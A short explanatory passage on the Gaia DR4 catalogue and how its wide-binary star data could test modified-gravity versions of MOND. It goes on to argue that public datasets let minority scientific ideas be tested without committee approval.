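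According to the Observatoire de Paris' *Gaia DR4* (2026), the European Space Agency published the new catalogue on 2 December 2026. It covers 66 months of observations, compared with 34 for the previous release, so the speeds should be much more accurate and hidden companions easier to find. If the pairs of stars obey Newton's law, the versions of MOND that change gravity will be very hard to defend. Milgrom has considered changing the law of inertia instead, which could lead to a different prediction for these pairs.

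The agency built Gaia to map the Milky Way and makes the data public. MOND's supporters could therefore test their idea without persuading a committee that it was promising, just as supporters of continental drift used magnetic records from ships whose director opposed the theory. A funder who can't tell which minority ideas will succeed can still pay for measurements that would test several of them.
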